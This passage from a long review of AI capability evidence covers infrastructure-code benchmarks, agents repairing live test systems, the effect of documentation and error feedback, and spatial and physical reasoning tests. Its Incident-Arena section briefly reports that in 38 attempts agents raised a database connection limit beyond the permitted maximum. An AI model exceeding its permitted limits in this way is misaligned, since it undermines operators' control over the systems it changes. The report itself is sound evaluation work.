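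*AIaCGateGuard* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz), a companion paper about the software behind the study, concludes that validity and security are "largely independent". This is right in the sense that matters most to a user, who cannot infer from a successful validation that a file is secure. WizardCoder's files, for example, were valid nearly as often as Gemini's but almost never secure.

However, it is too strong as a claim about models. In the table, the seven models' rankings by validity and by Trivy results have a correlation of about 0.8. Too few files passed Checkov for a useful ranking. The scanners also did not examine the invalid files, so the study cannot show whether valid files tend to be more secure than invalid ones.

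The Checkov results also sound worse than they are. The two rules that files broke most often require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to be replicated to another region. A team could reasonably do without either. Hase and colleagues ran all 458 IaC-Eval prompts on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They typically found five to fifteen breaches of Checkov's rules per file, but about 70% were low severity or informational. Newer models did not consistently produce fewer breaches, partly because they tended to create more resources, each of which can break rules.

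Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on 634 templates written by people. Small files have more findings per resource than large ones, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Files from every configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The gap was widest for files with a single resource (4.9 times) and was no longer statistically significant for files with twenty or more (1.4 times).

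Part of this gap comes from the prompts. Of the 100 scenarios, 52 explicitly ask for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login, and a model that complies adds to its count of findings. When Shaw left those scenarios out, the models still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings as the human templates, depending on the model and on how one classifies the prompts. A more serious problem is that the human templates came from public collections of production-style and reference infrastructure. The people who wrote them were not answering the same 100 prompts, and some presumably expected others to copy their work. The study is good evidence that models write less secure files than those in a decent public template library, but weaker evidence that they do worse than an engineer given the same instructions.

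### Changes that maintainers accept

Benchmarks that start from a blank file cannot test whether a change suits an existing system. A project's maintainers can judge this better, and their decisions to merge or reject proposed changes, called pull requests, are public on GitHub. For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code from January 2025 to May 2026.

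Some pull requests came from developers' own accounts but contained traces of an agent, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer. Within the same project, maintainers merged these 4 percentage points less often than pull requests with no trace of an agent. For agents that identified themselves openly, the gap was 8.4 points, even for the same type of change. Across all projects, the pull requests with traces had a higher merge rate, 87.4% compared with 78.9%, because the agents' changes were concentrated in different projects.

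The agents' changes may have suited the projects slightly less well, but maintainers may also have been more suspicious of work they knew came from an agent. Barrak and colleagues also checked 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests for wasteful or fragile settings, such as oversized servers. Agents introduced at least one such setting in 10.4% of cases, and people did in 10.3%.

This difference is much smaller than the one Shaw found, although the studies covered different kinds of problem. A developer will often have directed the agent and corrected its work before submitting the pull request, so the results reflect the developer's work as well as the agent's. Some of the changes counted as human probably came from agents that left no trace.

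### Repairs to running systems

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 combinations of agent program and model on live test systems. The 12 tasks included recovering a crashed machine and setting up a storage cluster. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, for example after a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. Not every task had all three kinds of check, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the drop. The best combination did everything right in 77.8% of its attempts.

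*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on 20 faults in realistic business applications. The applications run on Kubernetes, software that keeps the many programs of an online service running across a group of machines. An agent has an hour to find and repair each fault. Afterwards, a program sends traffic to the application for three minutes and measures its speed and errors. It also checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, that no protected data is missing, and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

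GPT-6 Astra did best, with 64.3% at its second-highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it solved 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 44%. The order of the top two is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks and three attempts per setting. The designers aimed for tasks that are difficult for leading models, so the scores are not estimates of how often an agent would succeed with an ordinary fault.

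Agents often found the right repair but still failed the task. The median agent took its first correct action after 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of 2,967 attempts the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of the other 41% failed because the agent stopped before the application had recovered, for instance while a backlog of jobs or duplicate database records remained. Most of the others failed a safety check. In 38 attempts, the agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it beyond the permitted maximum.

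Longer reasoning made little difference. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which could be chance, while the average cost more than doubled. In many of the failed attempts, the agents needed to watch the system for longer and then leave it alone, and a better file would not have helped.

Scores fall further when faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have resolved up to 78.5% of faults on SREGym, a benchmark of separate incidents. The paper's own benchmark introduces about sixty faults in an hour, with about six active at any time, and wakes the agent every two minutes. An agent earns a third of the credit for connecting a fault with the right alerts, a third for locating the cause and a third for the repair. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out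 of 100, and repairs were rare.

This test is deliberately extreme. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, which leaves the agent only a few turns to fix it, and a real team would rarely face so many faults at once. The methods also ran on only two underlying models, one of them Kimi K2.5, so the result does not measure the best models available in late 2026.

### Missing measurements

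The published scores for writing files are older than those for repairing systems, and may be well out of date. The newest model tested on Jouini's version of IaC-Eval is GPT-5.4, and the newest on SWE-InfraBench are from spring 2025. In *Incident-Arena*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, using the same agent program on the same tasks. A similar jump would raise GPT-5.4's 62.4% on IaC-Eval to above 80%, but this extrapolates from a different kind of work.

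Comparisons with people are even scarcer. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, which tests repairs to live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. People did far better in a job where the documentation is good and a computer can check the result. None of these studies reports how cloud engineers do on the same tasks when writing a file from a description, where the case for models is strongest. Without such scores, nobody can calculate the z-score needed to place infrastructure code in a model's capability profile.

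## What access to documentation adds

Giving a model a searchable reference manual can help more than replacing it with a newer model. In Jouini's tests, searching the documentation raised GPT-4o's score from 41.4% to 70.4%, above the 62.4% that the newer GPT-5.4 scored without it. When GPT-4o could also read the error messages from the automatic checks and retry up to three times, its score rose to 84.4%.

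Documentation grounding means basing an answer on reference text or schemas the model can consult, rather than on what it learned in training. If this accounts for most of the models' strength at infrastructure code, they should lose that strength wherever the documentation is missing or out of date. Good documentation alone will not make them as strong in another field if their strength comes from error messages instead.

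### One wrong argument, four sources

Suppose a model makes one of the mistakes from the previous section's table and writes the subnet's new range under `cidr` instead of `cidr_block`. The mistake is natural because a popular package of ready-made Terraform code for Amazon networks has a setting called `cidr`.

| Source | What it contains | Effect on the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from training | Traces of the public code and manuals in the training data | May cause it, by mixing up two similar settings |
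| Retrieved reference page | A description of each subnet argument, with examples | Corrects it, if the search finds the right page |
| Machine-readable schema | A list of the permitted arguments and their types, which a program can extract from the Amazon plug-in | Corrects it, if the model receives the list |
| Error message | "An argument named "cidr" is not expected here." | Reveals it but does not give the right name |

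Given the error, the model may correct the name or just delete the line. The schema marks `cidr_block` as optional because some subnets use only IPv6 addresses, so Terraform would accept the file without it. Amazon's servers would then reject the request to create a subnet with no address range.

Jouini found that invented settings were mainly a problem for a small model. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still failed 69 tasks after searching the documentation and retrying, 27 of them because it invented settings. GPT-4o still failed 29, only two of them for that reason.

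Most of these mistakes do not come from outdated knowledge. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) took 326 arguments that Terraform had rejected in GPT-4o's files and looked them up in the plug-in's change history. Only 17 had once been valid, and they classed the other 309 as inventions. The count of inventions is probably too high, because the method has no category for a real argument in the wrong place. One published example, `set_identifier`, is a real setting for its resource type but is not allowed inside that resource's nested blocks.

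### Reference pages compared with schemas

Nekrasov and colleagues also tested whether reference pages or schemas help more, using GPT-4o and 457 tasks from a corrected version of IaC-Eval. The first method was the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cut the reference pages into pieces of up to 1,500 characters and turned each piece into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. It did the same with the user's request, then added to the prompt the five pieces whose numbers were closest to those of the request.

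The second method used the same search only to identify the relevant types of resource. It then looked up their arguments in a database built from the plug-in's schema and added descriptions and an example from the manual. Both methods added about the same amount of text.

| | Memory alone | Retrieved pages | Schema database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that passed Terraform's checks | 37.2% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
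| Share of those files that met the request | 72.9% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Correct overall | 27.1% | 52.5% | 58.4% |

Refinements to the second method raised the overall score to 62.6%, but nearly all the improvement came from the first row. With documentation, the model wrote many more legal files, though a legal file was about as likely as before to be the wrong one.

Part of this plateau may come from the tests. In one example, the user asked for a web server environment and the model left out the setting `tier="WebServer"`. The model failed the test, although Terraform uses that value by default. The gains from retrieval may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers collected documentation only for the 199 resource types in the benchmark. Amazon's plug-in has more than 1,000, so a search would have many more chances to return the wrong page.

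### Error messages first, documentation second

In the SWE-InfraBench experiments, Tarasova and colleagues gave seven models feedback and a second attempt at the tasks they had failed. Brief feedback included the error and the number of tests passed. Full feedback added the names of the tests and a detailed trace of each failure. In versions that also provided documentation, the model wrote search keywords along with its first answer, and a program fetched matching pages from Amazon's manuals for the second attempt.

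| Model | One attempt | Brief feedback | Brief feedback and documentation | Full feedback | Full feedback and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 44% | 51% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32% | 52% | 52% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 41% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 40% | 45% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 40% | 46% | 48% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 14% | 21% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
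| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 15% | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| Average | 22.7% | 36.1% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 37.3% |

On average, a second attempt with brief feedback added 13 points, and one with full feedback added 19. Adding documentation raised scores by about 2 points when feedback was brief and lowered them by about 4 when it was full.

Some of the gain from feedback is luck, since a second attempt can succeed without any new information. In a separate trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38% of the tasks in two independent attempts, so its 40% and 41% with feedback are hardly an improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36% without feedback in the same trial, so brief feedback added about 8 percentage points and full feedback about 28.

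The full feedback also gave models an unusual amount of help. Tarasova and colleagues point out that the traces often contained the exact value a test expected, which a model could copy without understanding the problem. An engineer writing new infrastructure doesn't have these values, so the gains from brief feedback are a better guide to ordinary work.

The models chose their search keywords before they saw any error, so they could not search for what had gone wrong. This may explain why the pages helped so little, but it does not explain GPT-4.1's drop from 48% to 26%. The extra pages evidently made some models worse at using the feedback they already had.

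### Libraries newer than the model

Documentation should help most when the software has changed since the model was trained, because the model cannot remember the answer. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries (packages of ready-made code). All the changes came out after December 2023, and the models had finished training before then. Each model had to write a working example of the changed function, using either a short description of the change or that description plus the full documentation.

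With the description alone, the models tried to use the new version in 74.6% of cases, and 42.6% of those examples ran. Full documentation raised these averages to 92.9% and 66.4%. Of 270 examples from the strongest model, GPT-4o mini, the number that worked rose from 153 to 195. These gains probably understate what documentation adds, because even the short description was a kind of documentation and sometimes named the replacement function.

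The hardest cases were functions that had kept their purpose but changed a detail, such as the order of their arguments. Ashik and colleagues suggest that the model's memory of the old version competes with the documentation it is given. For these functions, GPT-4o mini produced 94 working examples without the full documentation page and 87 with it. Across all models and types of change, asking the model to reason first and then check its code against the page raised the share of examples that ran by about 11 percentage points, even though no tool had tested the code.

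Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same gap. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, explain that Google's new models do not know about themselves because nobody had written about them when they were trained. Google therefore made a "skill", a set of current instructions and sample code that an agent can open when it needs them. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 28.2% of 117 programming tasks without the skill and 96.6% with it. Newer models gained far more than older ones, perhaps because they were better at following instructions.

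The gain is smaller when a model can already complete most tasks without documentation. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives results for 21 tasks with Next.js, a framework for building websites. Access to documentation raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 71% to 100% and GPT 5.4's from 86% to 95%. With so few tasks, GPT 5.4's improvement amounts to two more successes.

Google and the Next.js team each tested documentation for their own product, on tasks where it was likely to contain the answer. The results show that current models can use a good documentation page very well, but the tests did not measure how often an agent will have one.

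### How retrieval fails

A documentation page may describe the wrong version of the software. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) notes that a single field that changed between versions of a plug-in can ruin an otherwise good example. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studies the same problem within a single project, where a search can return an old copy of the team's own code. Next.js now avoids mismatches by including its documentation in the software package, so both have the same version number.

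The search may also find the wrong page. Nekrasov and colleagues reviewed ten failed files and traced 70% of the invented or invalid elements to resources that the search had failed to identify. Including every related resource in one version of their system helped with some complicated requests but led to errors on simple ones. In Jouini's tests, the small Qwen model solved 45.7% of the tasks when it could run its own searches as it worked, compared with 32.8% when a program chose the pages in advance.

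Even the right page of documentation may leave out a necessary constraint. Amazon requires passwords for one type of database user to have 16 to 128 characters. Jouini says that such rules appear in Amazon's validation errors but not in the plug-in's documentation. An automatic optimiser used the errors from 80 trial runs to add several of these rules to Qwen's instructions, which raised the model's score from 45.7% to 53.2%. The optimiser had apparently already used many of the tasks in the final test, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

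An agent may also never read the documentation available to it. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reports in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* that documentation offered as optional skills was no better than no documentation unless the prompt explicitly told the agent to use the skills. With that instruction, the pass rate was at most 79%. It reached 100% when the agent's instructions always included a short index of the documentation.

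Agents seldom consult documentation in ordinary work either. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents turned to documentation first after only 5.4% of 2,034 failures. In many of the other cases, the error message may have been enough. But an agent that is confident in a setting it has made up has no obvious reason to look it up before an error appears.

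### A keyboard without a manual

A model can sometimes do without documentation if it can inspect the system itself. In Mollick's test of Claude Fable 5.2, the small keyboard had a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and Mollick could find no public instructions for programming it. From the code of the keyboard's two control apps, the model worked out how to set the colour of each key and how to read the knob and joystick. It then wrote six working games, including a version of Simon and a safecracking game played with the knob.

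This is only one informal trial, but it shows that a model does not need a manual written for human readers. The apps contained the exact commands that the keyboard accepts. In one respect, code like this is better than a manual, because it cannot be out of date for the device it controls. Nekrasov and colleagues relied on the same advantage when they extracted Terraform's schema from the plug-in, after finding the reference pages too inconsistently formatted.

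In *Working with Terraform*, Jari Haikonen describes using a language model to repair a project in which Terraform's records, the configuration files and the real Amazon network all disagreed. The model worked well when Haikonen gave it the files and an inventory of the network. Without them, it made plausible but wrong guesses about how the files were organised. Terraform's plan provided feedback by listing the remaining differences between the files and the network.

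Inspection works only if the relevant facts are written somewhere the model can read. A control app's code contains the commands for a key's light, but a company's configuration files may not record why a server exists or who would notice if it disappeared.

### Live systems without a written record

Some infrastructure work is poorly documented. In *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (2026), Dave Beckett contrasts ordinary programming with production engineering, the work of running and changing systems while people are using them. An open-source project usually publishes its code, a description of what the code should do, and tests that check the code against the description. Production engineering has no equivalent set of materials. Terraform files cover part of what a company runs, but the instructions for operating it are mostly private and assume that the reader knows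 the system. Each published failure report describes a unique event, and lawyers have often removed the revealing parts.

Beckett argues that collecting more documents will not by itself close this gap. Companies have good reasons to keep their procedures secret, because the details can help competitors and attackers. A written procedure also cannot describe the system's state at the moment someone follows it. In 2017 an Amazon operator was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from the storage service S3 and mistyped one input. The command removed far more servers than intended, including some that supported two other parts of the service, and the restart took hours. The procedure was correct, so better documentation of the command might not have prevented the failure.

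Beckett argues from experience, without measurements, and goes a little too far in treating the central work as impossible to check automatically. Incident-Arena, the benchmark of faults described in the previous section, checks repairs to running applications by sending traffic through them. But it uses test systems with faults that its designers chose, which is much easier than judging a change to a company's live database. Beckett also accepts that some parts of the job are easy to check, such as forecasting capacity or comparing two sets of permissions. Some infrastructure work is therefore documented and checkable, but less of it than the phrase "infrastructure code" suggests.

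### Which gains come from documentation and which from feedback

Jouini's results seem to give documentation about twice as much credit as feedback:

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 41.4% | 14.0% |
| With documentation search | 70.4% | 45.7% |
| With documentation search and error messages | 84.4% | 62.9% |

In the SWE-InfraBench results, by contrast, feedback produced large gains and documentation almost none. Much of the disagreement may come from the order in which the two were added. Jouini added documentation first, and Tarasova and colleagues added feedback first. Both can remove invented settings, so whichever comes first is credited with fixing mistakes that either could have fixed. Neither study tested all four combinations of the two, which a clean comparison would require.

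Some of the gain in the second row of the table also has causes other than access to documentation. An optimiser that gave Qwen one worked example, but no documentation search, raised its score to 45.2%, almost the same as with the search. For a small model, at least, seeing how to lay out an answer may have helped as much as the documentation.

The evidence indicates that documentation helps more than error messages when software is new to the model, because an error message rarely contains the name of a function the model has never seen. If the model roughly remembers a tool, error messages can correct many of its mistakes and reveal rules that the manual leaves out. Most infrastructure code uses familiar tools, since Terraform and Amazon's main services are years old. Error messages are probably more important than documentation for a strong model doing familiar work, though no published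 experiment has measured their effects separately for the models of late 2026.

Documentation and retries cannot supply a requirement that nobody has told the model. With both, 14 of GPT-4o's files still passed Terraform's checks but failed Jouini's specification. Eleven of them passed once the model could read the specification, mostly because it revealed the internal names mentioned in the previous section. Companies have their own rules about names, regions and approved components. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server* describes software that gives an agent access to such rules, but HashiCorp has not published a measurement of how much it helps.

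## Tests of spatial and physical reasoning

A model has to work out the layout of a particular apartment, or where a particular ball will roll, from a picture, a video or a description, because no manual describes them. In 2024 leading models did little better than chance on several classic tests of this kind, but by late October 2026 one model had matched people at drawing floor plans from photographs. The tests measure quite different skills, and many of the low scores come from models that are now at least a year old.

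### Four abilities

| Ability | Sample item | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving a scene | Here are two lines. Which pair of reference lines has the same angle between them? | The model misread the picture |
| Holding a layout in mind | You stand next to the bat and face the book. In which direction is the apple? | The model cannot view the arrangement from another position |
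| Predicting motion and contact | The arrow shows the cue ball's direction. Will it hit ball 1 in the next 3 seconds? | The model cannot follow a path through time |
| Estimating quantities | The billiard balls are 57.4 mm across. How fast is the orange ball moving at 1.00 seconds? | The model measured or scaled wrongly |

Machining the brass part from the first section requires all four. A machinist reads the drawing, imagines the part turned over in the vice, predicts whether the cutter will hit the jaws, and estimates how far the metal will bend.

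A wrong answer to a spatial question seldom shows which ability failed. Suppose a picture shows a bat at (0, 0), a book at (0, 5) and an apple at (3, 0). Someone at the bat who faces the book has the apple directly to the right. A model that answers "left" may have rotated the scene the wrong way, or it may have misjudged where the apple is in the picture. An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving the model the same scene as text. If it answers correctly, it probably misread the picture.

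### Near-chance scores in 2024

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) concluded that it had not yet emerged. Their benchmark, SPACE, adapts 15 tasks from research on human and animal cognition. In five of them, the model watches a video of a walk through a simulated environment, then has to point towards landmarks, judge distances, choose the right map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. Psychologists have used shortcuts since the 1940s to test whether an animal has a mental map of a place or has only memorised a path.

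| Task, seen from eye level | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing towards a landmark | 32.0% | 29.0% | 25% | 82.8% |
| Judging distances | 36.5% | 34.4% | 25% | 83.2% |
| Choosing the right map | 33.3% | 27.5% | 25% | 96.6% |
| Finding a shortcut | 6.4% | 0% | 0% | – |

When Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the eye-level video with a view from above, GPT-4o's shortcut score, which combines reaching the goal with taking a direct route, rose to 25.9%. Its pointing score stayed near chance at 29.5%, so difficulty with perspective does not explain the poor pointing.

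Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of the spatial intelligence of animals. They did not test any animals, so this comparison relies on older experiments with different set-ups and is less secure than the comparison with people.

In 2024, models' scores varied widely on the other ten tasks, which resemble puzzles in a paper-and-pencil aptitude test. They were near chance at recognising a rotated 3D shape (33.3% at best, compared with 78.5% for people) and at taking another viewpoint. The models did better at choosing the picture with the correct water level in a tilted container, where GPT-4o scored 59% and people 94%. Claude scored 90.5% at finding target objects in a grid, close to the human 95%.

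### Cluttered photographs and multiple views

SPACE uses simulated scenes and simple drawings, while *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about real images. Each image shows 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D geometry. When given four options, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9% and people scored 87.6%. Without options, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9% and people scored 64.9%.

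The lower score without options does not mean that the models understood less. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its multiple-choice score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

GPT-5-mini scored 54.3% with options, which gives a k of 39%. That is about what it scored without options, so lucky guesses can explain the whole difference. The same calculation gives people a k of 83%, far above the 64.9% they scored without options. The options may help people understand the question, or graders may have rejected some sensible answers that did not match the expected one.

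The OpenAI models in that study were small. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the full GPT-5. Its evaluation, EASI, combines eight existing benchmarks, with about 24,000 questions in total, and sorts the tasks into six capabilities.

GPT-5 reached human level on two of six kinds of spatial task: estimating measurements, such as the size of a room, and describing how objects in the same picture are arranged. It was well behind people at reconstructing an object from limited views, taking another viewpoint, following folding or assembly, and solving problems that combine several such steps. These four tasks require the model to work out something the images do not show, while most of what it needs for the first two is visible.

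The gap was widest on questions that required several pictures. GPT-5 scored 84.4% on CoreCognition, a test of basic concepts, but 41.8% on MMSI-Bench, whose questions each involve more than one image, according to a table on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that reproduces EASI's results. Yang (2026) reports in *MMSI-Bench* that people score 97% on the same test. The models' errors included mislocating objects within a picture, failing to match the overlapping parts of two pictures, wrongly imagining a change of position, and using faulty logic.

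Specialised training may help. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, reports that its SenseNova-SI-1.3 model scored higher on average than Google's Gemini 3 Pro across the eight benchmarks and did particularly well at taking another viewpoint. SenseTime researchers also built EASI, so the company knew the tests well.

### Speeds and sizes from video

In 2025, models came closest to human performance at estimating quantities. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has 3,355 questions about 569 videos, some of them simulated and others from a laboratory or the internet. Each question gives one fact, such as the diameter of a ball, and the model must calculate another size, or a speed or acceleration.

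A known measurement, such as an object's size, gives the scale of the video. Suppose a ball 57.4 mm across covers 41 pixels, so each pixel represents 1.4 mm. If the ball moves 10 pixels between frames and the video has 30 frames a second, it moves 300 pixels a second. Its speed is therefore 300 × 1.4 = 420 mm a second.

Li and colleagues give partial credit for answers that are close. They compare each answer's relative error with ten limits, from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 points, and the score is the share of limits that the error stays below. An answer that is 12% off stays below eight of them and scores 0.8. People averaged 55.6 out of 100, compared with 53.1 for GPT-5.1, 49.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

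Matching human performance is a low bar here. Someone whose answers were all off by about a quarter would score between 50 and 60, and measurements that inaccurate would be useless to a machinist. A person with a ruler and a frame-by-frame video player would presumably do much better than one judging by eye.

The models' scores also came partly from knowing how fast things usually move. Li and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which they removed the video, or kept it and changed the supplied number to an unrealistic one:

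| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and true fact | 56.1 | 60.9 | 34.2 |
| True fact, no video | 39.0 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Video and altered fact | 15.4 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

Without the video, GPT-5.1 kept more than two thirds of its score, and GPT-5 scored higher than it did with the video. When a given number was changed to alter the scale, the models tended to give answers that would be normal in everyday life but were wrong for the new scale. For videos of falling objects, GPT-5.1 often gave an answer close to the standard acceleration of gravity even when the video showed a different motion. Relying on familiar physics instead of the evidence shown is a serious fault in any system meant to judge a particular set-up.

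GPT-5.1 sometimes made the opposite mistake. When told that a car was 5,670 metres long, it used that figure in its calculation without identifying it as absurd. Instructions to work step by step did not reliably help. They lowered GPT-5.1's score to 27.7, and Li and colleagues found that in most models, early errors in measuring pixels grew during the calculation.

### Collisions on a billiard table

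*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict motion. It gives them a drawing of seven numbered balls on a table, with an arrow showing the cue ball's direction and a number giving its speed. The model has to predict which balls and walls the cue ball will hit, and where every ball will be after one to five seconds.

The prompt supplies the physics. Collisions lose no energy, and friction is so weak that a ball rolling at 1 metre a second slows by only about 0.1 metres a second in five seconds. The rest is mostly geometry. For example, suppose a ball is 1.5 metres along a 2-metre table and rolling towards the far end at 0.4 metres a second. Ignoring friction and the ball's width, it travels 1.2 metres in three seconds. It reaches the wall after 0.5 metres and rolls back 0.7, so it ends 1.3 metres along. Another ball in its path would change the motion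 after they collide.

| Model | Ball collisions, average over all time spans | Positions after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 78.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.7% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 seem able to predict where the balls will end up but not what they will hit. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models produce plausible positions better than they represent causes. A simpler explanation is that most balls never move. In a scene without a collision, a model can place six of the seven balls correctly, or 86%, by reading their starting positions from the picture. The position scores after one second may therefore mainly measure perception.

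Wang and colleagues also found a "stasis bias", a tendency to predict that nothing will happen when the outcome is hard to work out. The low collision scores fit this bias only if the benchmark uses an unusual marking scheme that gives credit mainly for collisions that do occur. About half the scenes contain no collision, so under ordinary marking a model that always answered "no" would be right about most balls and score well above 15.7%.

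Longer reasoning largely made up for GPT-5.4's weakness on collisions. GPT-5.4-Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, scored 78.0%, compared with 15.7% for the standard version, and used roughly eight times as much text. Longer reasoning did not clearly help models read clocks, and an error in reading a picture is harder to correct by reasoning than an error in following a path.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 73.6%, and led on wall collisions with 90.3%. The overall scores are less reliable than the separate ones because they don't match the published weights. For example, Kimi K2.5's three scores combine to 43.8% under those weights, but its published total is 42.0%. Tracing five seconds of nearly frictionless billiards by eye is hard, and Wang and colleagues did not test any people, so it is unclear whether 73.6% is weak by human standards.

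### Vision or reasoning

Many of these tests begin with a picture, so a model that reasons well about space can still fail by misreading the picture. SPACE can help check this because 14 of its 15 tasks also exist as text, with letters and numbers arranged in a grid. The text version is easier for three tasks, but the others match the pictures closely. On a task that involved taking another viewpoint, GPT-4o scored 26.5% with pictures and 55.5% with text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for remembering the order in which blocks lit up rose from 56.5% with pictures to 97.5% with text. Poor vision was a large part of the problem in 2024, but not all of it, since GPT-4o completed only 21.5% of the mazes even as text.

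In January 2026, Guo, Yang and colleagues released SiT-Bench, a benchmark of 3,892 problems about rooms, streets, games and robots (*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*). It uses written descriptions, often with distances and angles, instead of images. People scored 74.4% overall, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%.

| Kind of problem | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the viewer or of objects | 92.8% | 83.0% |
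| Depth and distance | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Seeing from another position | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Mental rotation | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Layout of a whole scene | 44.5% | 80.0% |
| Contact between hands and objects | 27.8% | 71.5% |
| Result of a robot's action | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| Drawing up a map from a description | 8.3% | 26.8% |

The gap is 15 points even without pictures, so vision cannot fully explain it. Gemini 3 Flash matched people on several problems about a single relation or movement, but did much worse when it had to combine many statements into one consistent layout. Some other models improved when they reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, rose from 37.1% to 43.7%.

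The two rows about hands and robots are the closest to physical judgement, since they cover things like whether two robot arms will manage to lift something. Gemini 3 Flash scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model overall, scored 51.8% on the questions about hands. It is unlikely to be twice as good at reasoning about grasping. The wording of those questions or their answer options may favour some models for reasons unrelated to physics. A description can also leave out a detail that the original picture showed, although Guo and colleagues used another model and human experts to remove such questions.

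Newer models have nearly solved the simplest text problems. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* describes particles on a square board, then lists up to 200 moves and turns. In a short example, a particle faces south, moves one step backwards, and then the whole board turns 180 degrees, so the particle ends up facing north. GPT-5 answered 73.9% of such questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 99%. Snorkel AI has since archived the test.

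In Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a set of 80 text questions about 3D scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8%, but all 16 models failed two questions, one about the signed angle of a turn and one about which direction is "left". The models usually reversed a sign or gave the right-hand direction. A reversed sign would be a serious error if the output steered a machine. Some answers in that part of the test failed because they omitted a required step or the final answer line, so not every failure was spatial.

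Both vision and reasoning probably held models back, and reasoning has probably improved faster on problems with a short, exact description. SiT-Bench's long, untidy descriptions are a better test of whether a model can assemble a whole layout, but its published results include no model newer than Gemini 3 Flash.

### Floor plans from photographs

Blueprint-Bench 2 tests whether an agent can work out the layout of an apartment from photographs. Andon Labs gives the agent about 20 interior photographs, and the agent must draw a floor plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and keeps a notepad throughout, so it can record common patterns and improve its method.

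A program turns each plan into a list of rooms and connections and compares it with the true one. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections, which is the number that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the real hall leads to the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and the kitchen leads to the living room. If the agent gets the first three connections right but connects the living room to the hall, the plans share three of five distinct connections, and the similarity is 0.6.

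The number of doors in each room counts for 20% of the score. The overall density of connections and the number of rooms each count for 10%, and the total number of doors and the orientation each count for 5%. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1.

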